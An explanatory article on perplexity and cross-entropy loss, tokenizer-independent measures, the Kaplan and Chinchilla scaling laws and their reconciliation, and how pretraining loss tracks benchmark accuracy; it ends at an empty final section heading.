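# Perplexity in scaling laws, and where it fails to predict what language models can do

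## What is perplexity, and what does it measure?

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on very large ones. The lower a model's perplexity on a text, the more probability it gave to the words the text contained. Speech researchers at IBM proposed the measure in the 1970s. Today it matters mostly because of scaling laws, formulas that use small training runs to forecast the outcome of a large one. These formulas usually forecast the logarithm of perplexity. People who build or regulate AI would rather know whether the finished model will write working programs or answer medical questions, and researchers disagree about how well perplexity predicts those abilities.

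### From next-token prediction to perplexity

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, usually keeping common words whole and breaking rarer ones into pieces. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, the standard textbook of the field, describe how training uses these probabilities. The training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next and takes its negative logarithm. Then it moves on one position, feeding in the true text whatever the model had predicted. The average over all $T$ positions is the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss:

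$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

In general, cross-entropy compares two whole probability distributions. Here the "true" distribution puts probability 1 on the token that occurred and 0 on all others, so every other term drops out. A model that was certain of each token, and right, would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which is the same as one over the probability of the whole text, with the $T$-th root taken to correct for length:

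$$\text{Perplexity} = e^{L} = p(w_1,\dots,w_T)^{-1/T}$$

The programmer and author Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the recipe with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token, and that a model gives them these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Probability given the words before | Negative log, in bits (base 2) | Negative log, in nats (base e) |
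|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1/16 | 4 | 2.773 |
| really | 1/8 | 3 | 2.079 |
| like | 1/2 | 1 | 0.693 |
| chocolate | 1/16 | 4 | 2.773 |
| Average | | 3 | 2.079 |

The loss is 3 bits, or 2.079 nats, per token, so the perplexity is $2^3 = e^{2.079} = 8$. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same answer, since the product of the four is 1/4096 and the fourth root of 4096 is 8. On this sentence, the model did as well as one choosing among eight equally likely tokens at every step.

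Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so log-perplexity and cross-entropy loss are the same number. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), treats the terms as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity and loss look different on a chart, however, because equal steps in loss are equal ratios in perplexity. For example, cutting the loss by 0.1 nats always cuts perplexity by about 9.5%.

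The "choosing among eight" reading comes from the older idea of a branching factor, the number of words that can follow any given word. An earlier chapter of the same textbook, *N-gram Language Models*, illustrates it with a language of three words, red, blue and green, and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of exactly 3. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the same text, because three words can still follow at every step but red is much more likely. On 1.5 million words of real text from the *Wall Street Journal*, a model that used only how common each word is had a perplexity of 962. A model that also used the previous word had a perplexity of 170, and one that used the previous two words had a perplexity of 109.

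### Why a lower loss means better compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it well. To store text compactly, we give short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. The best length for a token of probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is the value in the table's bits column. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, can encode a whole text to within a couple of bits of the sum of these lengths. Stored as plain text, "I really like chocolate" takes 23 bytes, or 184 bits, while the ideal code under the model above takes 12 bits. The receiver needs a copy of the model to decode it, so this method saves space overall only when there is a lot of text. Every reduction in loss shortens the code by the same proportion, which is why Pachocki can describe training a language model as training a compressor.

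A model's loss on representative text also gives an upper bound on how unpredictable the language itself is, because no code can, on average, use fewer bits than the entropy of its source. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) built a model at IBM that predicted each word from the two before it. Its loss gave an upper bound of 1.75 bits per character of printed English, which they hoped others would keep lowering.

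### Comparing models that use different tokenizers

The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. If a second tokenizer splits "really" into "real" and "ly", and "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", the same sentence has six tokens instead of four. Suppose a model using this tokenizer gives the whole sentence the same probability as before, 1/4096. The total is still 12 bits, but the average falls from 3 bits per token to 2, and the perplexity falls from 8 to 4, even though the prediction is no better.

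*Apples to Apples?* (2026), a paper on comparing models across languages, describes an extreme case in which text is in a script that was absent from a model's training data. The tokenizer breaks the text into very small pieces, down to single bytes. This raises the token count and lowers the average loss per token, so the model can seem to predict a language it was never trained on. Jurafsky and Martin therefore recommend perplexity for comparing models that share a tokenizer.

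For models that don't, the usual remedy is to divide by something the tokenizer cannot change, the length of the text in bytes. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion for a loss $L$ in nats:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

The first tokenizer gives $4/23 \times 2.079/0.693 = 0.52$ bits per byte. The second gives $6/23 \times 1.386/0.693$, which is 0.52 again.

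Some papers report byte-level perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the number of bits per byte. *zip2zip* (2025) uses this measure because it tests a method that merges tokens while the model is running, which changes the token count. On multilingual web text, Microsoft's 4-billion-parameter Phi-3.5 had a byte-level perplexity of 1.88, or 0.91 bits per byte. The merging method raised this to 2.00, or 1.00 bits per byte, a modest loss of predictive quality that per-token figures could easily have hidden.

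Bits per byte depends partly on the tokenizer, although many papers call it "tokenizer-independent". *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this by scoring untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. These models would all get the same score if the measure didn't depend on the tokenizer. But their scores differ when they use the common type of tokenizer, which builds its vocabulary by merging frequent sequences of bytes. On English web text, the score is best with a vocabulary of around 24,000 tokens, and two published tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each differ by 0.88 bits per byte before any training.

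This is because the tokenizer has learned from data even if the model hasn't. Frequent strings have become single tokens, so spreading probability evenly over tokens already favours ordinary text. By contrast, a tokenizer that just cuts text into blocks of $k$ bytes learns nothing from data. It has $256^k$ possible tokens, so with uniform probabilities each token takes $8k$ bits, and the score is 8 bits per byte for every $k$.

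Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no replacement can fully fix this. Ideally, a measure would give its best score only to the true distribution, give equal scores to equal predictions, and give untrained models equal scores. A measure with the first two properties must depend only on predictions and must distinguish between different ones. Untrained models with different tokenizers usually make different predictions, so such a measure cannot give them equal scores. Bits per byte lacks the third property, but it is still a sound measure of how many bits a model and its tokenizer together need to encode a given text.

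### Training stages, held-out text and benchmarks

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous corpus, mostly text from the web, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to lower the loss. The resulting base model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and work through problems, using example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and rewards strengthen the behavior that worked. Raschka summarizes post-training as giving the model access to the knowledge it gained in pretraining. The loss in scaling laws is normally the pretraining loss.

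Developers measure that loss on validation text, which they keep out of the training data. If test passages leak into training, the model gives them too high a probability and the perplexity comes out too low. Perplexity depends on the text as well as the model. For example, *Byte Language Models* reuses the small validation set for OLMo 3, an openly documented model. The set contains 18,523 documents, including web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts, computer code and Wikipedia articles.

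Unlike perplexity, benchmarks measure success at tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, one of the best known, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 areas, from medicine to law. To score a base model on such a question, a program commonly appends each option to the question, computes the probability the model assigns to it, and counts the item as correct if the right option has the highest probability. The option can be just the letter or the full text of the answer, and the two versions can give different scores. In exact-match scoring, which is common for mathematics, the model writes its own answer, and the program checks whether it matches the reference answer.

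Chance level is the score expected from guessing, which is 25% with four options and close to zero on most exact-match tests. An untrained model may not score exactly at chance. In Schaeffer and Koyejo's tests with option letters, a model that gave every option the same probability scored 22.95% on MMLU, because the scoring program breaks ties by choosing the first option, which is correct for that share of the questions.

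### Perplexity and word errors in speech recognition

The question of whether better prediction improves performance is about as old as perplexity. A speech recogniser of the 1970s combined an acoustic model, which scored how well a candidate word fitted the sound, with a language model, which estimated how likely the word was at that point. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM coined the term "language model" for the second part. The group also wanted to quantify how hard a recognition task was, and the obvious measure was vocabulary size.

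In *Perplexity—a Measure of the Difficulty of Speech Recognition Tasks*, Jelinek, Mercer and colleagues (1977) used counterexamples to show that neither vocabulary size nor branching factor measures the difficulty of speech recognition tasks, and proposed perplexity instead. For example, a task from Carnegie Mellon University had 1,011 words and a perplexity of 6.41 per word, while an IBM task with only 250 words had a slightly higher perplexity of 7.74. They acknowledged in the abstract that perplexity has "certain weaknesses".

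For a while, perplexity predicted speech recognition errors well. The usual score for a recogniser is its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* reports an experiment by Lee and Chen on *Wall Street Journal* sentences, in which only the language model changed. With a model that predicted each word from the one before it, perplexity was 110 and the error rate was 7.4%. When the model used the previous two words, perplexity fell to 58 and the error rate to 5.1%.

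The relation between perplexity and error rate is much looser across tasks. In figures from a lecture page, *Performance vs. Perplexity*, conversational speech has a lower perplexity than *Wall Street Journal* text (100 to 150, against 200 to 250) but twice the error rate (30% against 15%). This isn't quite a fair test of perplexity, since casual speech is also harder to hear, and according to the page, acoustic confusion between likely words is the dominant factor. A proper test has to use the same speech with different language models, and the models have to differ in more than how many previous words they use.

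Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld (1998) ran such a test in *Evaluation Metrics for Language Models*. They built more than thirty varied language models and compared each one's perplexity with its word error rate. Perplexity tracked errors very closely among models that predict from the last few words and were trained on text of the same kind as the test. The relation weakened when they included other types of model. They then tried two substitutes that were also quick to compute. One extended perplexity with information about the model that perplexity leaves out, and the other imitated a recogniser's errors by generating artificial sets of competing transcriptions. Both predicted errors better than perplexity did for the more varied models, but the researchers concluded that no measure they had tried was accurate enough to evaluate language models for speech recognition effectively.

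Clarkson and Robinson (1999), in *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, also wrote that recent research had shown the correlation between perplexity and speech recognition performance to be weaker than people once thought, and called this a major problem for anyone developing language models. Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf (1999), in *A New Metric for Stochastic Language Model Evaluation*, proposed replacing perplexity with a metric that compares the correct word's score with the score of the word the model ranked highest at that point. Their metric hints at why the correlation is weak. A recogniser makes an error when a rival word beats the correct one, but perplexity depends only on the probability of the correct word, not on the strength of its closest rival.

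## Why are scaling laws fitted to loss and not to benchmark scores?

Developers can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they choose its size and the amount of training text by extrapolating from much smaller runs. They fit scaling laws to loss rather than benchmark scores because they can measure loss far more precisely in small runs, and it changes far more steadily with scale.

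### Why loss is easier to forecast

A benchmark score is noisy because it averages over few questions. Suppose a model would answer half of all possible questions of some kind correctly, and we test it on 500 of them. The standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/500}$, or 2.2 percentage points, so 95% of such tests would give a score between about 45.6% and 54.4%. If a model twice the size would get 52% right, and each model took its own set of 500 questions, the smaller model would score higher about a quarter of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take 250,000 questions.

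Loss is averaged over far more items than a benchmark score is, so its sampling error is small. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that made scaling laws popular, used a test set of 660 million tokens. Losses on individual tokens vary a lot, because some tokens are easy to predict and others nearly impossible. If their standard deviation were 3 nats (a round figure for illustration), the standard error of the average would be about 0.0001 nats. The true error is larger because neighbouring tokens are not independent, but it would stay below 0.004 nats even if every thousand tokens counted as only one independent token.

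Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by roughly 0.02 nats between training runs that differ only in their random seed. By their formula, doubling the parameters of a model with a loss of 3 nats lowers the loss by about 0.15 nats, more than seven times as much.

Loss is also what training minimises, whereas skill at medical questions improves only as a by-product. Measuring loss therefore takes almost no extra computation. The scaling analysis in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the DeepMind paper behind the model Chinchilla, didn't need a separate test set. The models saw each piece of text only once, so the loss on the next batch of training text was a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text.

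Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because small models mostly score at chance level. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, even GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters scored only 43.9%. When small models all score about 25%, a forecaster has no trend to extrapolate. A later section discusses why scores can stay at chance level for a long time and then jump.

Loss has no such flat stretch. The tokenizer that Kaplan and colleagues used has 50,257 tokens, so a model that guessed evenly among them would have a loss of 10.8 nats. For models trained on ample data, they found

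$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. This puts a model with 400,000 parameters at 4.3 nats and one with 1.5 billion at 2.3. Formulas of this shape are called power laws. Every doubling of $N$ multiplies the loss by the same factor, here 0.95, and the points form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Similar laws held for the amount of data and for compute, some of them over more than seven orders of magnitude. The loss on books and Wikipedia, which the models had not trained on, fell in parallel.

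Kaplan and colleagues wrote that it would be important to find out whether a lower loss means better performance on relevant tasks, and warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability. They compared this to economic growth, whose smooth total does not show which particular technologies are behind it.

### The three parts of the loss

If loss followed a pure power law, it would eventually approach zero, which is impossible because nobody can always know the next word. Kaplan and colleagues found that their formulas would contradict each other even sooner. Their recipe for efficient training added little data as compute grew, so at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, the loss predicted from compute would fall below the lowest loss their data law allowed for that amount of text.

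They concluded that the laws must break down by the crossing, at a loss of about 1.7 nats, and conjectured that this loss might be close to the entropy of language. The compute at the crossing was about $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, uncertain by a factor of ten either way. In 2020 they described this as many orders of magnitude away, but DeepMind's Gopher, published the next year, used $5.8 \times 10^{23}$.

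Hoffmann and colleagues put the floor into the formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters are constants estimated from training runs.

$E$ is the irreducible loss, the loss of an ideal predictor that assigns every continuation its true probability. It should equal the entropy of the text, so its value depends on the type of text and the tokenizer.

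The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss that comes from the model's finite size. A transformer (the standard design for language models) with $N$ parameters can represent only some of the possible ways of turning a context into probabilities, and even the best of these has a higher loss than the ideal predictor.

$B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss a model has compared with the best possible model of its size, because it was trained for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

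Hoffmann and colleagues noted that theoretical results for simpler networks and for this type of training suggest a value of about 1/2 for both exponents, but their own fit gave 0.34 and 0.28. Loss therefore falls more slowly with scale than those results would suggest.

To estimate the constants, they trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. A program then searched for the five values that brought the logarithm of the predicted loss closest to the logarithm of the observed loss. The measure of closeness was the Huber loss, which penalises small errors by their square but large errors only in proportion, so that a few odd runs cannot dominate the fit. Such a search can get stuck in a poor solution, so they repeated it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result. The published formula is

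$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting these numbers in gives

$$L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94 \text{ nats}$$

or a perplexity of about 6.9. By this formula, 87% of Chinchilla's loss is irreducible, and the shortage of data costs about twice as much as the limited size of the model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, and its terms are 1.69, 0.052 and 0.251. Its larger size saves 0.031 nats and its smaller amount of data costs 0.088, which leaves it at 1.99 nats with a perplexity of 7.3.

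### How to split compute between parameters and data

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The compute budget $C$ is therefore about $6ND$, and a developer who has fixed $C$ can increase $N$ only by reducing $D$. Substituting $D = C/6N$ into the formula leaves $N$ as the only unknown:

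$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

As $N$ grows, the middle term falls and the last one rises. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

In other words, making the model 1% larger reduces the size term by about $\alpha$ percent of itself, and the matching 1% cut in data increases the data term by about $\beta$ percent of itself. At the best split, these amounts are equal. Solving for $N$ and $D$ gives

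$$N_{\text{opt}} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \quad D_{\text{opt}} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \quad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

If the two exponents are equal, parameters and tokens should both grow with the square root of compute, and the number of tokens per parameter stays constant.

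Chinchilla doesn't satisfy the condition under the published constants. The size side comes to $0.34 \times 0.083 = 0.028$ and the data side to $0.28 \times 0.163 = 0.046$, so a smaller model with more data should have done better. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the formula put the best model for this budget at 40 billion parameters. They also estimated the best split in two more direct ways. In the first, they trained each model size for four different lengths and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and found the size with the lowest loss. Both methods gave a larger model of about 70 billion parameters, which is the size they built.

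The mismatch came from errors in the fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI did not have the original data, so for *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the Chinchilla paper's charts. They fitted the same formula to these points and got different constants. One cause was rounding. The Chinchilla paper prints $\beta$ as 0.28, but a comment in its source files has 0.2849, and the difference matters when the number raised to that power is in the trillions. The original search had also stopped too early. It averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the program treated the search as finished. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed this.

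The table applies all three sets of constants to Chinchilla and to its budget of $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

| Constants | Irreducible | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss | Best split of the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 32 billion parameters, 3.0 trillion tokens |
| Published, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 | 41 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens |
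| Re-fit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 | 73 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |

The predicted losses differ by less than 3%, but the data term more than halves and the best model more than doubles in size. The re-fit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the two direct methods and with Chinchilla. A formula can therefore predict loss well and still be wrong about how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data.

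Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent for $N_{\text{opt}}$ between 0.454 and 0.455, a range so narrow that it should have raised suspicion. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs, when there had probably been fewer than 500. Besiroglu and colleagues' own estimate of the exponent was 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02. Their estimates of the separate constants are much less certain. For example, $B$ is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293.

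Twenty tokens per parameter is meant to give the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, without accounting for the cost of running the model afterwards. Smaller models cost less to run, so developers often choose a smaller model than the formula gives and train it on more tokens, which is called over-training. The extra training compute is modest near the optimal size. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model 0.6 times that size needs about 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

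### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann recommended different splits

Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that the best model size grows with compute $C$ as $C^{0.73}$, and the amount of data as only $C^{0.27}$. With ten times the compute, a developer following this advice would make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much text. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, both would grow by a factor of about 3.2.

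The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that Kaplan's advice seems to contradict his own exponents, because loss fell faster with more data (0.095) than with more parameters (0.076). Kaplan based the advice on another finding, that larger models learn more from each token and so need less text to reach a given loss.

The industry followed the earlier advice for two years. GPT-3, Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG were all trained on about 300 billion tokens, despite their very different sizes. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two rules by training two models with $10^{21}$ operations each. One had 4.7 billion parameters, close to Kaplan's optimum, and the other had 2.8 billion, close to their own. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. At full scale, Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher and beat it on most tasks, scoring 67.6%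 on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%.

They blamed the disagreement on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, for all their models. When they read off losses earlier in a run, the learning rate had not yet come down, which made short training look worse than it was.

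Two papers from 2024 tested this explanation and rejected it. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then corrected the set-up one step at a time. They used over 900 training runs in all. The table shows their results on one of two web datasets.

| Set-up | Exponent for model size | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
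|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Also counting the output layer | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuning batch size and optimiser for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The output layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving out this layer understates the compute by about 10% in the larger models but by about 90% in the smallest. The warm-up is an initial period in which the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the small models should have trained in total, so they needed extra tokens to get past it. The batch size, the amount of text used for each adjustment to the model, was also too large for small models, which had time for only a few hundred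 adjustments. Learning-rate decay, the suspected cause in the original explanation, made little difference, and the last row matches Hoffmann and colleagues' result without it.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, the table of numbers that represents each token to the model, because this made their trends cleaner. The table is a negligible share of a large model, but it makes up half of a model with around 10 million other parameters. Leaving it out therefore exaggerates growth. An increase from 10 million to 1 billion parameters by Kaplan's count is 100-fold, but the total number of parameters grows only about 52-fold.

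Pearce and Song rewrote the Chinchilla formula in terms of Kaplan's parameter count, which leaves out embeddings, and simulated training runs over Kaplan's range of sizes. The exponent was 0.74 to 0.78, depending on which Chinchilla constants they used. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. These runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

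The two papers attribute different shares of the error to each cause, partly because they explain different numbers. Kaplan's exponent was 0.88 before a correction for batch size and 0.73 after it. Porian and colleagues started from 0.88, which left a larger gap to explain by warm-up and tuning. Both papers trace the error to small models, where a shortcut that is harmless at large scale distorts the measurements.

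### When a smooth fit is wrong

Researchers could not have detected this error from the fit itself. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction of Kaplan's law, the fitted line explained 99.9% of the variation in the best model size on the dataset in the table, compared with 99.7% for the corrected law. Distortions that grow steadily as models shrink also produce a straight line, but with the wrong slope.

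Poor tuning can also hide a real law. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked whether a law fitted to them predicted the loss of models with up to 268 million. For each size they drew training configurations at random, varying the batch size, the learning rate and other settings, and kept the best results. With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible. With 16, the points were still too noisy for a reliable fit, and with 64 a law appeared but extrapolated poorly. They got an accurate law only with 256.

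A scaling law describes the best loss that each model size can reach, and randomly chosen configurations rarely come close to it in small models. Only 7.9% of random configurations brought a 4-million-parameter model within 0.1 bits per character of its best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. At those rates, the chance that at least one of four random configurations comes that close is 28% at the smaller size and 73% at the larger. A lightly tuned experiment therefore overstates the best loss for small models, by amounts that vary with size.

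Thorough tuning is feasible at this scale because compute grows with the square of model size when tokens grow in proportion. One run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. Other choices had less effect on whether a law appeared at all. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters and got a reasonable law from each. Learning-rate decay cut the squared error of the extrapolation by 98%, although Porian and colleagues had found that it hardly affects the best split of compute between parameters and tokens.

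Even well-tuned scaling laws become unreliable far from the data they were fitted to. When Lourie and colleagues fitted separate laws to independent sets of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data but gave widely varying values for the irreducible loss. Small models' losses are far above the irreducible loss, so they provide little information about its value. At large scale, however, the irreducible loss makes up most of the predicted loss. The Chinchilla re-fit has the same weakness, as it raised the irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82 but barely changed the total predicted loss.

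This uncertainty can change which design looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer, one that rescales the signals passing through the network before each block of computation (pre-norm) and one that rescales them after it (post-norm). Pre-norm did better at every size they tested. When each version was fitted with its own irreducible loss, the fitted curves eventually crossed and predicted that post-norm would do better at larger sizes, but when both shared one value, pre-norm stayed ahead. The runs were not enough to determine which assumption was right, and the researchers preferred pre-norm partly because it did better at the sizes they had tested.

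The power law may be only an approximation. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their results at high compute, so projections from their smallest runs differed from projections from their largest. They took this as a sign that they might still be overestimating the best model size.

The constants also depend on the training text. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their analysis on a web dataset and on computer code, found exponents of 0.50 and 0.53 for model size, and concluded that the choice of data mattered little. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models on 23 versions of a web corpus, which they made by filtering it, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite it. Both the exponents and the other constants changed, and the best number of tokens per parameter varied by orders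 of magnitude. Some versions that did best at small scale did worse than others at larger scale. The figure of twenty tokens per parameter therefore applies to particular training data, and a developer who changes the data needs to fit the law again.

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed the field in *(Mis)Fitting* and concluded that the choice of equation, the training set-up and the optimisation method can each change the fitted law and therefore a study's conclusions.

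### GPT-4's forecasts

The best-known success of the method is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss, described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI made the forecast soon after training began, without using any results from the run. It fitted a power law in compute, plus a constant for the irreducible loss, to the losses of smaller models trained in the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the forecast.

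OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, using smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It took the negative logarithm of the share of attempts that succeeded on each problem, averaged this across problems, and fitted a power law to the average instead of extrapolating the percentage of problems solved. This average behaves much like a loss, but it is infinite if a model never solves one of the problems. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the group shown in the report and almost as good for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

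The same report included a task, Hindsight Neglect, where the trend reversed. Each item describes a bet and its outcome, and the model must judge whether taking the bet was the right decision given what the person knew at the time. In every test item, a bad bet won or a good one lost. Earlier models did worse on this task as they got larger, apparently because they judged the decision by its result. Extrapolating from those models would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 got almost every item right. OpenAI gave this as an example of an ability that remained hard to predict.

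## How well does pretraining loss track benchmark accuracy?

Pretraining loss tracks benchmark accuracy closely when researchers average over many tasks and compare models trained on the same data. Under those conditions, base models with equal loss tend to score alike even if their sizes are very different. The definition of loss doesn't guarantee this, because a benchmark score depends on the probabilities a model gives to a few answers, while the loss averages over every token in a large body of text, most of it unrelated to the test.

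### Models of different sizes with the same loss

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, studied OPT, a family of language models from Meta that share a tokenizer and the same 300 billion tokens of training text. They tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, for six model sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. This let them compare a large model early in training with a small one that reached the same perplexity much later.

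Xia and colleagues gave the checkpoints 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. Each prompt began with two solved examples. When they plotted average accuracy against perplexity on held-out text, the curves for models of different sizes largely overlapped. The curves did not overlap as closely when plotted against compute or training tokens. At equal compute, smaller models scored higher than larger ones (except for the very smallest), and at equal numbers of training tokens, larger models scored higher.

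The likely reason is that OPT models learn the same things in the same order. Xia and colleagues also tracked predictions for individual tokens, and found that models of different sizes made similar predictions when their perplexities were similar. But the match isn't perfect. They generated text by choosing continuations that the 125-million-parameter model considered more likely than a 30-billion-parameter model did. The text was grammatical but odd, describing, for example, a day that fortunately "wasn't all that great". Perplexity on this text rose with model size, whereas it falls on ordinary text.

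Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked at benchmarks individually. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on 12 benchmarks, six in each language. On each benchmark, the three models' scores fell on the same curve when plotted against training loss, but on most benchmarks they formed separate curves when plotted against compute.

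Du and colleagues report Pearson correlations between loss and benchmark score. A correlation of −1 means the points lie exactly on a downward-sloping straight line. The correlation was −0.994 on both TriviaQA (trivia questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a description), −0.903 on MMLU, and −0.874 on GSM8K (math word problems).

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Loss and scores both improve during training, so they would correlate strongly across the checkpoints of any single run, as would almost anything else that changes steadily over time. The overlap between the curves for different model sizes is more informative. To check it, Du and colleagues trained another 28 models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. The finished models also largely fell on common curves, whatever their combination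 of size and data.

On MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K, and the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, all three of the larger models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats, a perplexity of 9, and improved from there. For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct option, which can show gains too small to change an answer, and found the same threshold. The 28 smaller models stayed near chance on all four benchmarks, so the evidence that the threshold is the same for every size comes from only three models.

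Xia and colleagues saw a similar pattern in six BIG-Bench tasks, where accuracy rose sharply once perplexity fell below 8. These numbers don't show whether the two thresholds mark the same level of ability, because the tokenizers and texts were different.

Du and colleagues found the same overlap in two model families trained by other groups, Pythia and Meta's LLaMA. The one exception was LLaMA's 65-billion-parameter model, which, during the first tenth of its training, scored below smaller models with the same loss. Du and colleagues read LLaMA's losses and scores off published charts, and they suggest that smoothing of those charts may explain the mismatch.

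### Comparing models from different developers

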